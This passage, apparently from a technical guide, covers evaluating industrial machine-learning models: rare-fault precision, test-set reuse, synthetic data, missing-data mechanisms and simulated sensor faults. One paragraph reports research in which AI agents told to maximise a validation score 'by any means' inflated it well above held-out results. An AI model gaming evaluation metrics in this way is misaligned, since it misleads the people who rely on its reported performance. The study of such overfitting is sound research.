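The virtual sensor's engineers had six charges of catalyst in the archive and kept the sixth for the test. They may have hundreds of laboratory samples from that charge, enough to measure the model's error on it precisely. But a test on one charge doesn't show how much the error varies between charges, so it cannot support a confidence interval for the model's error on the seventh.

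### Rare faults

Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of faulty cases than a plant produces, because developers collect faulty cases on purpose. The share of alarms that are real can therefore be much lower in the plant than in the test. Sensitivity is the share of faulty parts that a model flags, and specificity is the share of good parts that it passes. Suppose both are 99 per cent and one part in 1,000 is faulty. Among 100,000 parts, 100 are faulty and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 good parts, which is 999 false alarms. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9 per cent.

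This share is the model's precision. With π for the prevalence, the proportion of parts that are faulty,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}.$$

The table shows scores in per cent for the same model on two sets of parts. The last row is for a model that never raises an alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

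| Measure | Half of the parts faulty | One part in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99 | 99 |
| Specificity | 99 | 99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 99 |
| Precision | 99 | 9 |
| F1 | 99 | 17 |
| Accuracy of a model that never raises an alarm | 50 | 99.9 |

Precision, F1 and plain accuracy depend on how common faults are in the test set, so a reader needs to know that prevalence to interpret them. If one case in 1,000 is a fault, a model that never raises an alarm can have a higher accuracy than one that catches 99 per cent of the faults but also raises some false alarms. Sensitivity, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUROC do not depend on prevalence.

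Developers can save effort by measuring sensitivity on a few hundred faulty parts collected for the purpose and specificity on ordinary production, then calculating the precision at the plant's own prevalence. If one part in 1,000 is faulty, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.1 per cent for half of the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes 3,000 good parts with no false alarms.

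The first group of measures stays constant only if the kinds of fault stay the same. A model that finds every pit a technician has cut into a bearing may miss the faint early damage that is more common in service, which would lower its sensitivity whatever the prevalence of faults. The average error of numerical estimates also depends on the mix of cases. If the virtual sensor is wrong by an average of 0.1 percentage points in normal operation and 1 point during upsets, its mean absolute error is 0.12 when upsets make up 2 per cent of the test records and 0.28 when they make up 20 per cent. Reporting the two errors separately avoids this problem.

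### Using a test set more than once

A confidence interval also assumes that the test set had no part in choosing the model. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that broke this assumption. It used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and exceeded a threshold in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. The vote scored over 63 per cent on the held-out set. If the classifier had been chosen without that set, chance would rarely have moved its score more than a point from 50 per cent. But each chosen attribute agreed slightly with the held-out labels by accident,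 and the vote combined 500 of them. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part of the data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and to score the result.

The proposed remedy is to let the analyst consult the held-out set only through a program. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the program only confirms the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false gain.

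Reusing test sets in ordinary development has done much less damage. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two photograph collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade, by repeating the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking of models barely changed, however, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Newer models should have gained little on the new images if researchers had merely been fitting the old ones, so Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, not reuse. This gives a plant little reassurance, because careful researchers repeated a documented procedure and got a result that differed by more than ten times the half-width of the confidence interval.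 The interval covers only the random variation in sampling from one source.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) also found little evidence of substantial overfitting in 120 public competitions. Entrants could check their models repeatedly against one test set before they were finally ranked on another.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of such tuning directly. The researchers trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, then picked the best version once by validation score and once by test score. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight networks on each dataset. Picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two much smaller datasets. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same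 version. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, so Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should report tuning on the test set openly instead of treating it as a disgrace.

That is reasonable for a ranking, where every entrant's score is inflated by a similar amount. But plant operators need to know how large the error will be, and the inflation makes that estimate too optimistic. The experiment also ran only one random search each time and included no regression models, and Roth's results for choosing the best of ten models suggest that the bias can be larger on other data.

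Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that the damage is usually small because successful models are easy to describe. They had AI agents develop models using feedback from a validation set, then compressed each strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). Fresh agents given only the prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance. A prompt that short can hold little information about the chance features of the validation set. When the researchers instead gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short prompts.

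The mathematics behind this also gives an honest interval for a reused test set. If the feedback could have led to at most N different models, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate of whichever one emerges lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true error rate. Bertran and colleagues limit N by telling the agent only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to a seventh improvement. Because N enters through its logarithm, the cost is moderate. For 5,000 cases, with a total risk of 5 per cent shared equally among seven improvements, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first to 4.7 at the seventh.

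Small datasets and detailed feedback require more caution. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, re-analysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies, excluding runs where tuning could bring almost no gain. In about 60 per cent of the remaining runs, continued tuning on validation data did no harm, but in about 10 per cent it would have left developers with a model that performed worse on test data than the first one they tried. Schneider and colleagues consider small datasets a particular concern.

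Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks using only the feedback that a public leaderboard might release. When the feedback included a score for each task, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent when it included only an overall score. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. But a test report that lists a separate error for each of twenty faulty channels also gives detailed feedback, and developers who keep adjusting a model in response to it have twenty scores to fit. Whoever keeps the locked test set can reduce the risk by answering only "better" or "not better" and recording every request.

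### When real cases are scarce

At the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholms AB, a furnace that remelts steel needs a near-vacuum. Pumping out the air takes about twenty minutes and happens about once per working day. In *Testing of Machine Learning Models with Limited Samples* (2022), Chatterjee, Ahmed and colleagues wanted to predict the lowest pressure from the first minute of pumping, so that staff would learn of a leak or a failing pump early. Their ten months of records covered 203 pumping events at furnace M and 107 at furnace S.

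They made more data from a formula that links pressure to pumping speed, chamber volume and time. First they split the events from furnace M into starting pressures, pumping times and 40 distinct curves of pumping speed. Then they created 100,000 artificial events by drawing new starting pressures and times at random, mixing the curves in random proportions and calculating the resulting pressures. They trained three types of model, each once on 80 per cent of the real events from furnace M and once on the artificial ones.

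Every model then had to pass three checks. It could never predict a negative pressure for an artificial event. Its errors on real events had to stay within limits set by the company's experts, including a mean absolute error of at most 1.5 millibars and no single error above 25. It also had to predict to within 1 millibar over a large enough region of the artificial data. An ensemble of decision trees and a neural network, both trained on artificial events, were the only two of the six models to pass. On furnace S, training on artificial events had reduced the ensemble's mean error from 1.38 to 1.00 millibars and the network's from 2.08 to 1.29.

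In the first check, the network trained on real events predicted a negative pressure, which is physically impossible. Testing on 41 held-out events from furnace M had not revealed this fault. An artificial case can prove that a model is faulty if the case is physically possible and the answer is plainly wrong.

Passing such checks proves much less. All the information about pumping in the 100,000 events comes from the 203 real events and the formula and assumptions used to combine them, so the larger set cannot narrow a confidence interval for real operation. It also contains traces of every event from furnace M, which leaves only furnace S unseen by the models trained on it. Furnace S is a single furnace with the same volume and specifications as furnace M.

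The winning ensemble's largest error on furnace S was 21 millibars, so all 107 events were within the limit of 25. Even if the events are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.8 per cent on the share of future events that could exceed the limit, or about seven a year. A single error of 21 millibars adds about 0.2 millibars to the mean error over 107 events, so two such errors could account for the ensemble's whole improvement.

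Training on artificial data lowered the mean errors but left the largest error on furnace S above 20 millibars for all three types of model. Chatterjee and colleagues report that none of the six models captured events in which the lowest pressure was far from the training average. A leak or a failing pump would produce such an event, and the data contain too few of them to train or test a model.

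## Building a test set with unusable data

A tester can simulate a broken pressure gauge by taking held-out records and altering the readings with a formula. This fault changes only the number that reaches the model, so the tester can still score the estimates against the original laboratory values. Realistic leaks in a vacuum furnace are hard to simulate because a leak changes the pressure that the model has to predict. The test result depends heavily on which faults the tester chooses, and the plant's own archive is the best guide to that choice.

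### Measuring how the data fail

The tester should start from raw records, because engineers who build a soft sensor usually remove outliers and missing values first, as *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes, and this also removes much of the evidence about failures. Even raw records may differ from what the sensors sent. Plants store readings in a database called a historian, which often saves space by storing a reading only if it differs enough from the last one. A channel that never changes may therefore reflect an instrument fault or a historian setting. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) suggests asking the historian's administrator.

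For each channel, the tester records how often readings are missing or frozen, how long each episode lasts, what the plant was doing at the time and which other channels failed. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, Gupta (2026) did part of this for MAST, a British tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field for fusion experiments). Gupta sampled 300 experimental runs and measured how much of each instrument's data was missing.

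| Instrument | Average share missing (%) | Largest share missing (%) | Runs with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma current and coil sensors | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Magnetic flux loops | 3.7 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Soft X-ray cameras | 1.9 | 34.1 | 15 |
| D-alpha spectrometer | 14.4 | 42.5 | 7 |
| Interferometer | 15.0 | 42.5 | 23 |

The interferometer measures the plasma's density, and the spectrometer measures light from its deuterium. Gupta reports that the two were missing the same share of data in every run, a correlation of 1.000, because one trigger starts both. When it fires late, both miss the beginning of the run. If their gaps were independent, both would be blank at once about 2 per cent of the time, instead of about 14 per cent. However, the interferometer was absent from 23 runs and the spectrometer from only 7, so the perfect correlation can hold only for runs that contain both signals.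 A test set based on these records needs late starts that affect both instruments and complete absences that affect one.

Gupta's test scenarios include blanking both instruments together, blanking the start of the model's input, and blanking the last readings before a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Gupta bases the last scenario on the heat and electromagnetic disturbance that affect sensors at that moment, not on the 300 runs, where the long gaps came at the start. Gupta also notes that late starts may be peculiar to MAST, since instruments on other tokamaks reportedly fail more often once a disruption has begun. Failure records from one installation are therefore a poor substitute for records from another.

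A count of missing values should separate sensors that failed from sensors that were never installed. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) distinguishes values lost to hardware failure, a limited sensor range or the removal of outliers from quantities that nobody measures because a sensor would cost too much or could not be fitted. This matters for the oil-well records that the Brazilian company Petrobras publishes. Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues (2025), in *3W Dataset 2.0.0*, explain that they deliberately left missing and frozen variables untreated, which makes the collection useful for studying real faults. But every file lists the same 27 variables, including any that have no data.

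### Why readings are missing

Two channels can lose the same share of their readings for reasons with very different consequences. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows that whether an analyst may ignore the process that causes the gaps depends on what makes a gap more likely. The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains Rubin's three categories using the example of a weighing scale, and each category has a counterpart in the chemical plant.

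- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** every reading has the same chance of being missing. The scale's battery runs out, or somebody knocks a cable loose at the plant.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** the chance depends only on things that are in the data. The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and somebody wrote down the surface. The flow meter on channel 9 fails more often when the pump runs fast, and channel 3 records the pump's speed.
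- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** the chance depends on something that is not in the data, which may be the missing value itself. The scale fails more often under heavy objects. The flow meter fails when the flow is too high for it to measure.

If data are missing at random, the probability of the observed data splits into two factors, one for the gaps and one for the readings. With M for the pattern of gaps, φ for the parameters that govern it and θ for the parameters of the readings, *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) writes the log-likelihood as

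$$\log L(\theta,\phi) = \log f(M \mid x_{\text{obs}}, \phi) + \log f(x_{\text{obs}} \mid \theta) + \text{constant}.$$

To estimate θ, an analyst can maximise the second term and ignore the first. When the chance of a gap depends on the missing values, the likelihood no longer splits this way, and methods that rely on the split can give biased estimates.

The hardest case for a virtual sensor is a gap in its input data that depends on the concentration the sensor has to estimate. Suppose the concentration is high in 5 per cent of hours, and the thick liquid then stops the flow meter 30 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent otherwise. The meter is out in 2.45 per cent of all hours, and in 61 per cent of those hours the concentration is high. If a tester blanks 2.45 per cent of hours at random, only 5 per cent of the blanked hours have a high concentration, so the test rarely covers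 the conditions in which most real outages occur.

A tester cannot tell from the flow readings alone whether high flows go missing more often, because the missing readings are the ones needed to check. A link between gaps and concentration is easier to find, since the laboratory measures concentration separately. If staff kept taking samples while the meter was out, the tester can compare laboratory results from hours with and without a gap.

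Where the cause of the gaps remains unknown, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding more data about the cause or trying several assumptions to see how much the result changes. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tries three, with the same total share of missing data each time. Under these assumptions, gaps become more likely when the measured value is large, when one chosen variable is in a certain range, or when a combination of all the channels is high. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) imitates saturated sensors by giving each reading a weight of Φ(|z|) when choosing what to remove, where z is the reading's distance from its mean in standard deviations. This dependence is mild, since the weight can at most double from its value of 0.5 for an average reading, whereas the chance of a gap rises thirtyfold in the flow-meter example.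 *Closing the Loop* rightly limits its claim to the mechanisms it tested, since no finite list could cover every way gaps might depend on the process.

The pattern of the gaps also matters. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, removed between 5 and 30 per cent of the readings from 64 datasets, either at scattered points or in one continuous block. They filled the gaps with straight lines and used the damaged validation data to choose among three classifiers. When the validation data had a different pattern from the test data, the chosen classifier's balanced accuracy on the test data was 1.14 percentage points lower on average. The loss was negligible with 5 per cent missing and reached 2.46 points with 30 per cent. Most of it came from validating on blocks and testing on scattered gaps. In the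 opposite case the loss was small and not statistically significant. The losses are modest, but copying the pattern seen in the archive takes no extra work.

### A catalogue of faults

Missing readings are one kind of fault, and often the easiest to notice. Brandt and colleagues took ten faults from earlier catalogues of how sensors fail. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses eight, chosen for models that predict future values. Both groups first standardise every channel by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation (SD), so that temperatures, pressures and flows share one scale. A severity between 0 and 1 then sets how strong the fault is. The table compares the settings at severity 1.

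| Fault | Recorded signal | Brandt and colleagues | Windmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Too high or too low by a constant amount | 3 SD | 0.75 SD |
| Drift | The error grows with time | 3 SD by the end of the window | none |
| Noise | A random error in every reading | Errors with an SD of 3 | Errors with an SD of 1 |
| Spikes | Isolated extreme readings | Up to 3 SD either way, in 30% of readings | 7.5 SD, once per channel |
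| Scaling | Swings too large or too small | 3 times the true size | A quarter of the true size |
| Saturation | Readings stop at a limit | The limit reaches the mean, so the signal is flat | none |
| Stuck value | One value repeats | 3 SD above the mean throughout | The last good reading, for almost the whole window |
| Gap | No readings arrive | none | All channels, for about half the window |
| Timing error | Correct values at the wrong times | none | Half the window, stretched 5 times or compressed 10 times |

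Four of these faults have short formulas. Let z₀ to z_{T−1} be the standardised readings on one channel within the window of data that the model receives, let s be the severity and let k be the largest disturbance, which Brandt and colleagues set to 3. The damaged readings are

$$\text{noise:}\quad z'_t = z_t + \varepsilon_t,\quad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (sk)^2)$$

$$\text{drift:}\quad z'_t = z_t + sk\,\frac{t}{T-1}$$

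$$\text{saturation:}\quad z'_t = \min(\max(z_t, -h), h),\quad h = (1-s)k$$

$$\text{stuck value:}\quad z'_t = z_{a-1}\quad\text{for } a \le t \le b.$$

The first three formulas are from Brandt and colleagues. The last is from Windmann and colleagues, who make the length of the stuck period, from a to b, depend on the severity. Suppose the flow on channel 9 averages 40 cubic metres an hour with an SD of 2. At severity 0.5, the noise has an SD of 3 cubic metres an hour, the drifting meter reads 3 too high by the end of the window, and the saturated meter can only show values from 37 to 43. The stuck meter repeats one reading for half the window.

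A reader comparing two reports needs the formulas, because names and severities are not standard. Windmann and colleagues call a constant offset "Drift", and their offset at severity 1 equals the bias Brandt and colleagues apply at severity 0.25.

Standardising the data first can also make a simulated fault smaller than the real one. Suppose a flow averages 40 with an SD of 2. A meter that reads 10 per cent too high turns 40 into 44, an error of 2 SD. If a tester multiplies the standardised reading by 1.1 instead, an average flow doesn't change, because its standardised value is zero. To imitate the real fault, the tester should multiply the reading in its original units and then standardise it.

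Timing errors often arise in the network rather than in the sensor. Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021), in *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, consider data sent by UDP, a protocol that does not reorder late messages or resend lost ones. They either drop a chosen percentage of readings or swap them with earlier ones a few places away. A clock running at the wrong speed can instead stretch the signal. In an example from Windmann and colleagues, stretching a signal to twice its length turns readings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 into 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

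In a working plant, software usually fills gaps in the data before they reach the model. Benedick and colleagues reconstruct each dropped value, since a controller that expects a reading every second can detect when one is missing. Windmann and colleagues repeat the last good reading, which makes a gap look like a stuck sensor in the model's input. A model may perform well when the software fills a gap with the last reading and badly when it fills the same gap with zeros. The tester should therefore damage the data before they enter the plant's own filling and scaling software, and run that software as usual.

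### Severity, duration and number of channels

Severity 1 in a published benchmark is chosen for comparing models, and Windmann and colleagues state that their settings are not estimates of what happens in the field. Published measurements of real faults vary too much to help much. Offsets in the aerospace studies they cite range from 1.2 to 60 per cent of the nominal value. For the chemical plant, calibration records are a better source. If technicians have found the flow meter reading up to 4 cubic metres an hour too high at its yearly checks, the test should cover that range and go some way beyond it. It should also cover readings that are too low, because a model may react differently to them.

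The tester has to compare the duration of a fault with the length of the model's input window. Suppose the window covers the last two hours. If a meter's reading drifts by a total of 3 cubic metres an hour over a month, it changes by less than 0.01 within the window, so the model's input has an almost constant bias. The drift formula above puts the whole change into one window, so it describes a much faster failure. To test the slow drift, the tester applies a constant bias and increases it from one test to the next. A stuck meter needs testing both in its first two hours, when the window still contains good readings, and afterwards, when the whole window is flat.

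Brandt and colleagues damage one channel at a time, at 20 levels of severity. With the plant's twenty channels and the ten faults Brandt and colleagues use, this would make 4,000 settings, which are easy to compute because the model does not need retraining. The results show which channel raises the error when damaged. Windmann and colleagues instead damage more channels as the severity rises, up to half of them. With twenty channels, that means five at severity 0.5 and ten at severity 1. This is closer to a serious breakdown, but a rise in error may come from the stronger fault or from the larger number of channels, so they ran a separate check with a fixed share of channels.

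With either approach, the tester still needs to know which channels fail together. Twenty channels form 190 pairs, most of which share no cause of failure. The wiring diagram may show only a few groups that share a power supply, a network switch or, like the two fusion instruments, a trigger. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor at once. The tester should damage the data from each such group together, as well as from single channels.

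If the makers have already stated a claim, the tester takes the settings from it. To test the earlier claim about a channel that sticks for up to an hour, the tester makes each channel stick in turn, for various durations up to an hour and starting at many different moments, and checks that the estimate never moves by more than 0.2 percentage points.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The tester damages the input readings in each held-out record but keeps the laboratory value that serves as the target. Each record then gives two errors, one with intact readings and one with damaged readings. Since nothing else differs, the fault must have caused any change in error. Comparing a week with a broken meter to a week with a working one would also include the effects of any other differences in the process between those weeks.

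This reasoning fails if the plant's controller also uses the damaged sensor. Suppose the controller opens a valve whenever channel 9 shows too little flow. A meter stuck at a low reading would keep the valve open and change the actual concentration, so the archived laboratory value would no longer be the right answer. Windmann and colleagues exclude such cases from their benchmark because testing them requires a simulator of the process.

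Developers often train a model on artificial faults to make it more robust. If the tester then scores it on faults generated with the same formulas, a good result may only show that the model has learned to undo those formulas. Windmann and colleagues score models on eight faults that never appear in training. They set aside seven others, including a growing drift, two kinds of saturation and short bursts of lost data, for developers who want to train on faults. They also choose between models using only clean validation data, so the scored faults don't influence the choice.

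The two lists of faults are still closely related. Training on a growing drift helps prepare a model for a constant offset, and training on bursts of lost data helps prepare it for a stuck sensor. Good scores therefore show that the toughening carries over to similar faults, but not that it carries over to unfamiliar ones. Brandt and colleagues separate training faults from test faults less strictly. They trained one toughened model on bias, noise and blanked channels, all of which also occur in the scored tests. They tuned another using a few settings of the same three faults on validation data, and argue that the overlap with the full test is small.

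If operators know that a plant's flow meter sticks every winter, they have good reason to train the model on stuck readings. The tester can then report one result for the faults used in training and another for faults kept out of it. The first is relevant to the failures the operators expect, and the second to failures nobody has anticipated.

Windmann and colleagues advise checking a model against recorded faults from the system where it will run. The most direct way is to score the model on the period when the meter was broken, if laboratory values exist for that period. The score reflects every effect of the real fault, but there is no fault-free version of the same data to compare it with, so the tester cannot tell how much of the error the fault added.

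Testers can reproduce a recorded fault in clean data, so that each corrupted record has a clean version to compare it with. For a gap, the tester notes which readings are missing in the faulty period and removes the corresponding readings from a good period. For a drifting flow meter, the tester needs to know the true flow during the fault, perhaps from a second meter, and can then add the faulty meter's error to clean readings. The good period should resemble the faulty one. If the meter failed during start-up, its gaps should go into other start-ups, because moving them to ordinary hours would break the link between the gap and the state of the plant. Fault episodes used in training should not be reused in the test, just as data from the same bearing should not appear in both sets.

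### Scoring the damage

The basic score is the degradation ratio, the error under a fault divided by the clean error on the same records:

$$r_f = \frac{E_f}{E_{\text{clean}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the fault did not increase the error. Brandt and colleagues average the errors over all faults, channels and severities, then divide this average error under corruption by the clean error to get an average ratio. Windmann and colleagues report the largest of their eight ratios, the worst-fault ratio, together with the clean error and the error under the worst fault.

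Suppose a virtual sensor has a root-mean-square error of 2.0 on clean data, and always predicting the training average would give an error of 5.0. The tester applies three faults, all at the same severity.

| Test | Error | Ratio to clean error | Ratio in squared error | Ratio to naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Noise | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.48 |
| Drift | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.60 |
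| Stuck sensor | 5.6 | 2.8 | 7.84 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three faults | 3.67 | 1.83 | 3.84 | 0.73 |

With a stuck sensor, the operators would do better to ignore the model and assume the average concentration. A report that gave only averages would hide this, because the model's average error of 3.67 is well below the naive predictor's 5.0. The worst-fault ratio of 2.8 shows the problem when compared with the ratio of the naive error to the clean error, here 5.0/2.0 = 2.5. Any fault with a degradation ratio above 2.5 makes this model less accurate than the naive predictor. For a model with a clean error of 4.0, the limit would be 1.25.

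The same stuck sensor gives a ratio of 2.8 in root-mean-square error and 7.84 in mean squared error. Brandt and colleagues use root-mean-square error and Windmann and colleagues use mean squared error, so a reader must take the square root of Windmann and colleagues' ratios before comparing the two sets.

Gupta inverts the ratio, dividing the clean error by the error under each fault, and averages the results. A score of 1 again means no harm, and the example scores 0.62. This average is even less sensitive to a very large error under one fault. If the error with a stuck sensor rose from 5.6 to a million, the score would fall only to 0.50, because each of the three faults can lower the score by at most a third of a point.

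A worst-fault ratio can contain averages. Windmann and colleagues average over severities and randomly chosen channels before they look for the worst fault. Suppose that a stuck reading multiplies the error by 9 on one of twenty channels and does no harm on the other nineteen. The average ratio is then only 1.4, so a plant should also report the worst single channel. The largest of many measured ratios tends to be somewhat too high by chance, so the tester should repeat the worst case with new random draws, and on other held-out records if there are any.

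Brandt and colleagues also look for the lowest severity at which any fault on any channel makes the model no better than the naive predictor:

$$s_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\,s : E_{f,c}(s) \ge E_{\text{naive}} \text{ for some fault } f \text{ and channel } c\,\}.$$

If the three faults in the example had a severity of 0.5, this crossing severity would be 0.5 or lower, and the tester would have to try milder faults to find it. A low value can still involve a large disturbance. In their version of the stuck sensor, the severity sets the value at which the channel sticks, so even at 0.05 the model loses all information from that channel. A crossing at 0.05 may mean only that the model needs that channel.

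The crossing severity also depends on the choice of naive predictor. Brandt and colleagues use the training average, which is easy to beat when the concentration varies widely. Operators at the chemical plant already have the latest laboratory result, which is a few hours old but unaffected by a fault in the twenty sensors. If that result is usually closer to the true concentration than the training average is, a failing model becomes worthless at a lower severity than under the published definition.

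## What degraded-data tests have found

Three large tests of this kind, published in 2026, used models trained without special defences against bad inputs. Brandt and colleagues tested virtual sensors, Windmann and colleagues tested models that forecast future readings, and Gupta tested models that predict the plasma current in a fusion machine.

### Virtual sensors with one faulty channel

Brandt and colleagues used nine datasets, which cover air pollution, heart rate measured at the wrist, battery charge, tyre temperature, the sideways speed of racing cars and a simulated chemical plant. Four of the six models are neural networks. The other two, XGBoost and CatBoost, are gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it.

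The table gives averages over the nine datasets. The two error columns show each model's error divided by the lowest error any tested model achieved on the same dataset, so a model that was best on every dataset would score 1.

| Model | Type | Clean error | Error under faults | Degradation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | Convolutional network (slides filters along the signal) | 1.027 | 1.403 | 2.112 |
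| xLSTM-Mixer | Recurrent network (reads the signal step by step) | 1.222 | 1.209 | 1.529 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1.297 | 1.162 | 1.385 |
| TST | Transformer (compares all time steps with one another) | 1.329 | 1.476 | 1.716 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1.449 | 1.202 | 1.281 |
| PatchTSMixer | Network that mixes short patches of the signal | 1.889 | 1.705 | 1.395 |

ModernTCN was the most accurate model on clean data, but its error more than doubled under faults, while XGBoost's rose by 28 per cent. The battery data account for part of this gap, because ModernTCN's error on them grew to 9.2 times its clean value. Without that dataset, ModernTCN's error would rise by about 76 per cent and XGBoost's by about 20 per cent, and ModernTCN would still have the largest proportional increase of the six models.

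A model with a high ratio of error under faults to error on clean data can still be the better choice. On the heart-rate data, ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 5.3 beats per minute, a ratio of 2.2. XGBoost's ratio was only 1.3, but its error was higher, at 9.5 beats on clean data and 12.4 under faults. On the tyre data, the model with the higher ratio did worse under faults. ModernTCN's error rose from 2.4 to 11.4 degrees, while XGBoost's rose from 3.7 to 4.4. Under faults, ModernTCN was on average worse than the naive predictor, whose error was about 8.3 degrees. The tyre test set is small, however, at 280 windows.

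On the simulated chemical plant, the average error of five of the six models rose by 1 per cent or less, and ModernTCN's by 6 per cent. Yet each of those five models became no better than the naive predictor under some fault of severity 0.5 or less on a single channel. The average rise can be small despite such failures because it covers 33 channels, many of which may matter little. If one channel had caused all of XGBoost's 0.7 per cent rise, faults on that channel would have raised its error by about 23 per cent on average. XGBoost's error also had to rise by only about 31 per cent to match the naive predictor's.

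Five of the six models did no better than the naive predictor under at least one fault on each of the nine datasets, and the sixth, xLSTM-Mixer, did no better on seven. A channel stuck at a wrong value did the most damage to all six models, and a mild form of saturation did the least.

Model rankings also changed between datasets. ModernTCN had the lowest error under faults on the heart-rate data and the highest on the tyre data. Brandt and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so small differences may be due to chance, but the overall differences in degradation ratio were statistically significant.

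### Forecasts from faulty readings

Windmann and colleagues gave each model 96 hours of readings. In two tasks, it had to forecast one quantity six hours ahead, either fine dust at a site in Beijing or the power of a wind turbine. In the other two, it had to forecast 96 hours ahead for either all seven channels of an electricity transformer or all 862 road sensors in a California dataset. The researchers trained five types of model, none of them tree-based. They also tested a naive forecaster and, without further training, Chronos-2, a model pretrained on many other time series.

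The table shows which model had the lowest score on each measure. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Task | Clean error | Error under worst fault | Worst-fault ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine dust | GRU, 0.281 | GRU, 0.352 | TSMixer, 1.153 |
| Wind turbine | ModernTCN, 0.336 | GRU, 0.368 | GRU, 1.064 |
| Transformer station | PatchTST, 0.431 | DLinear, 0.548 | GRU, 1.064 |
| Road traffic | PatchTST, 0.453 | ModernTCN, 0.728 | DLinear, 1.177 |

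In three of the four tasks, the most accurate model on clean data did not have the lowest error under its worst fault. The same models led in two further rounds of training, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, choosing by clean error sometimes raised the worst-fault error only slightly. On the wind turbine, ModernTCN's worst-fault error was 8 per cent higher than that of GRU, a recurrent network. On road traffic, the worst-fault error of PatchTST, a transformer, was 4 per cent higher than ModernTCN's. Choosing by ratio could lead to a larger increase. GRU had the lowest ratio on the transformer station, but its clean error of 0.664 was already higher than DLinear's worst-fault error.

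Chronos-2 did poorly on all four tasks. Its clean error was about the same as the naive forecaster's for fine dust and higher for the wind turbine, so its low ratios on those tasks mean little. On the other two tasks its clean error was acceptable, but stuck sensors gave it the highest ratios of all the models, 1.448 and 1.911, which are increases of about 20 and 38 per cent in root-mean-square error.

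Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 struggles because nothing marks a stuck reading as faulty. A model that has never been trained on the task has to work out from context whether the sensor has failed or the process is steady. They did not test this explanation, but results with marked gaps are consistent with it. *$t_0$* (2026) blanked up to 75 per cent of the input to three pretrained forecasters and marked the blanks as missing. Even at 75 per cent, the errors on frequently sampled operational data barely changed. On a series of COVID deaths, however, Chronos-2's error grew to 4.4 times its value on clean data, and the other two models' errors grew to 5.7 and 6.5 times theirs. Part of Chronos-2's advantage came from forecasting related series together, so that one could make up for gaps in another.

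Pretrained models fared worse in a larger comparison. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasters on six datasets and placed each fault where the forecast depended most on the readings. Pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile under faults. The model with the second-lowest error on clean data had the highest error under faults.

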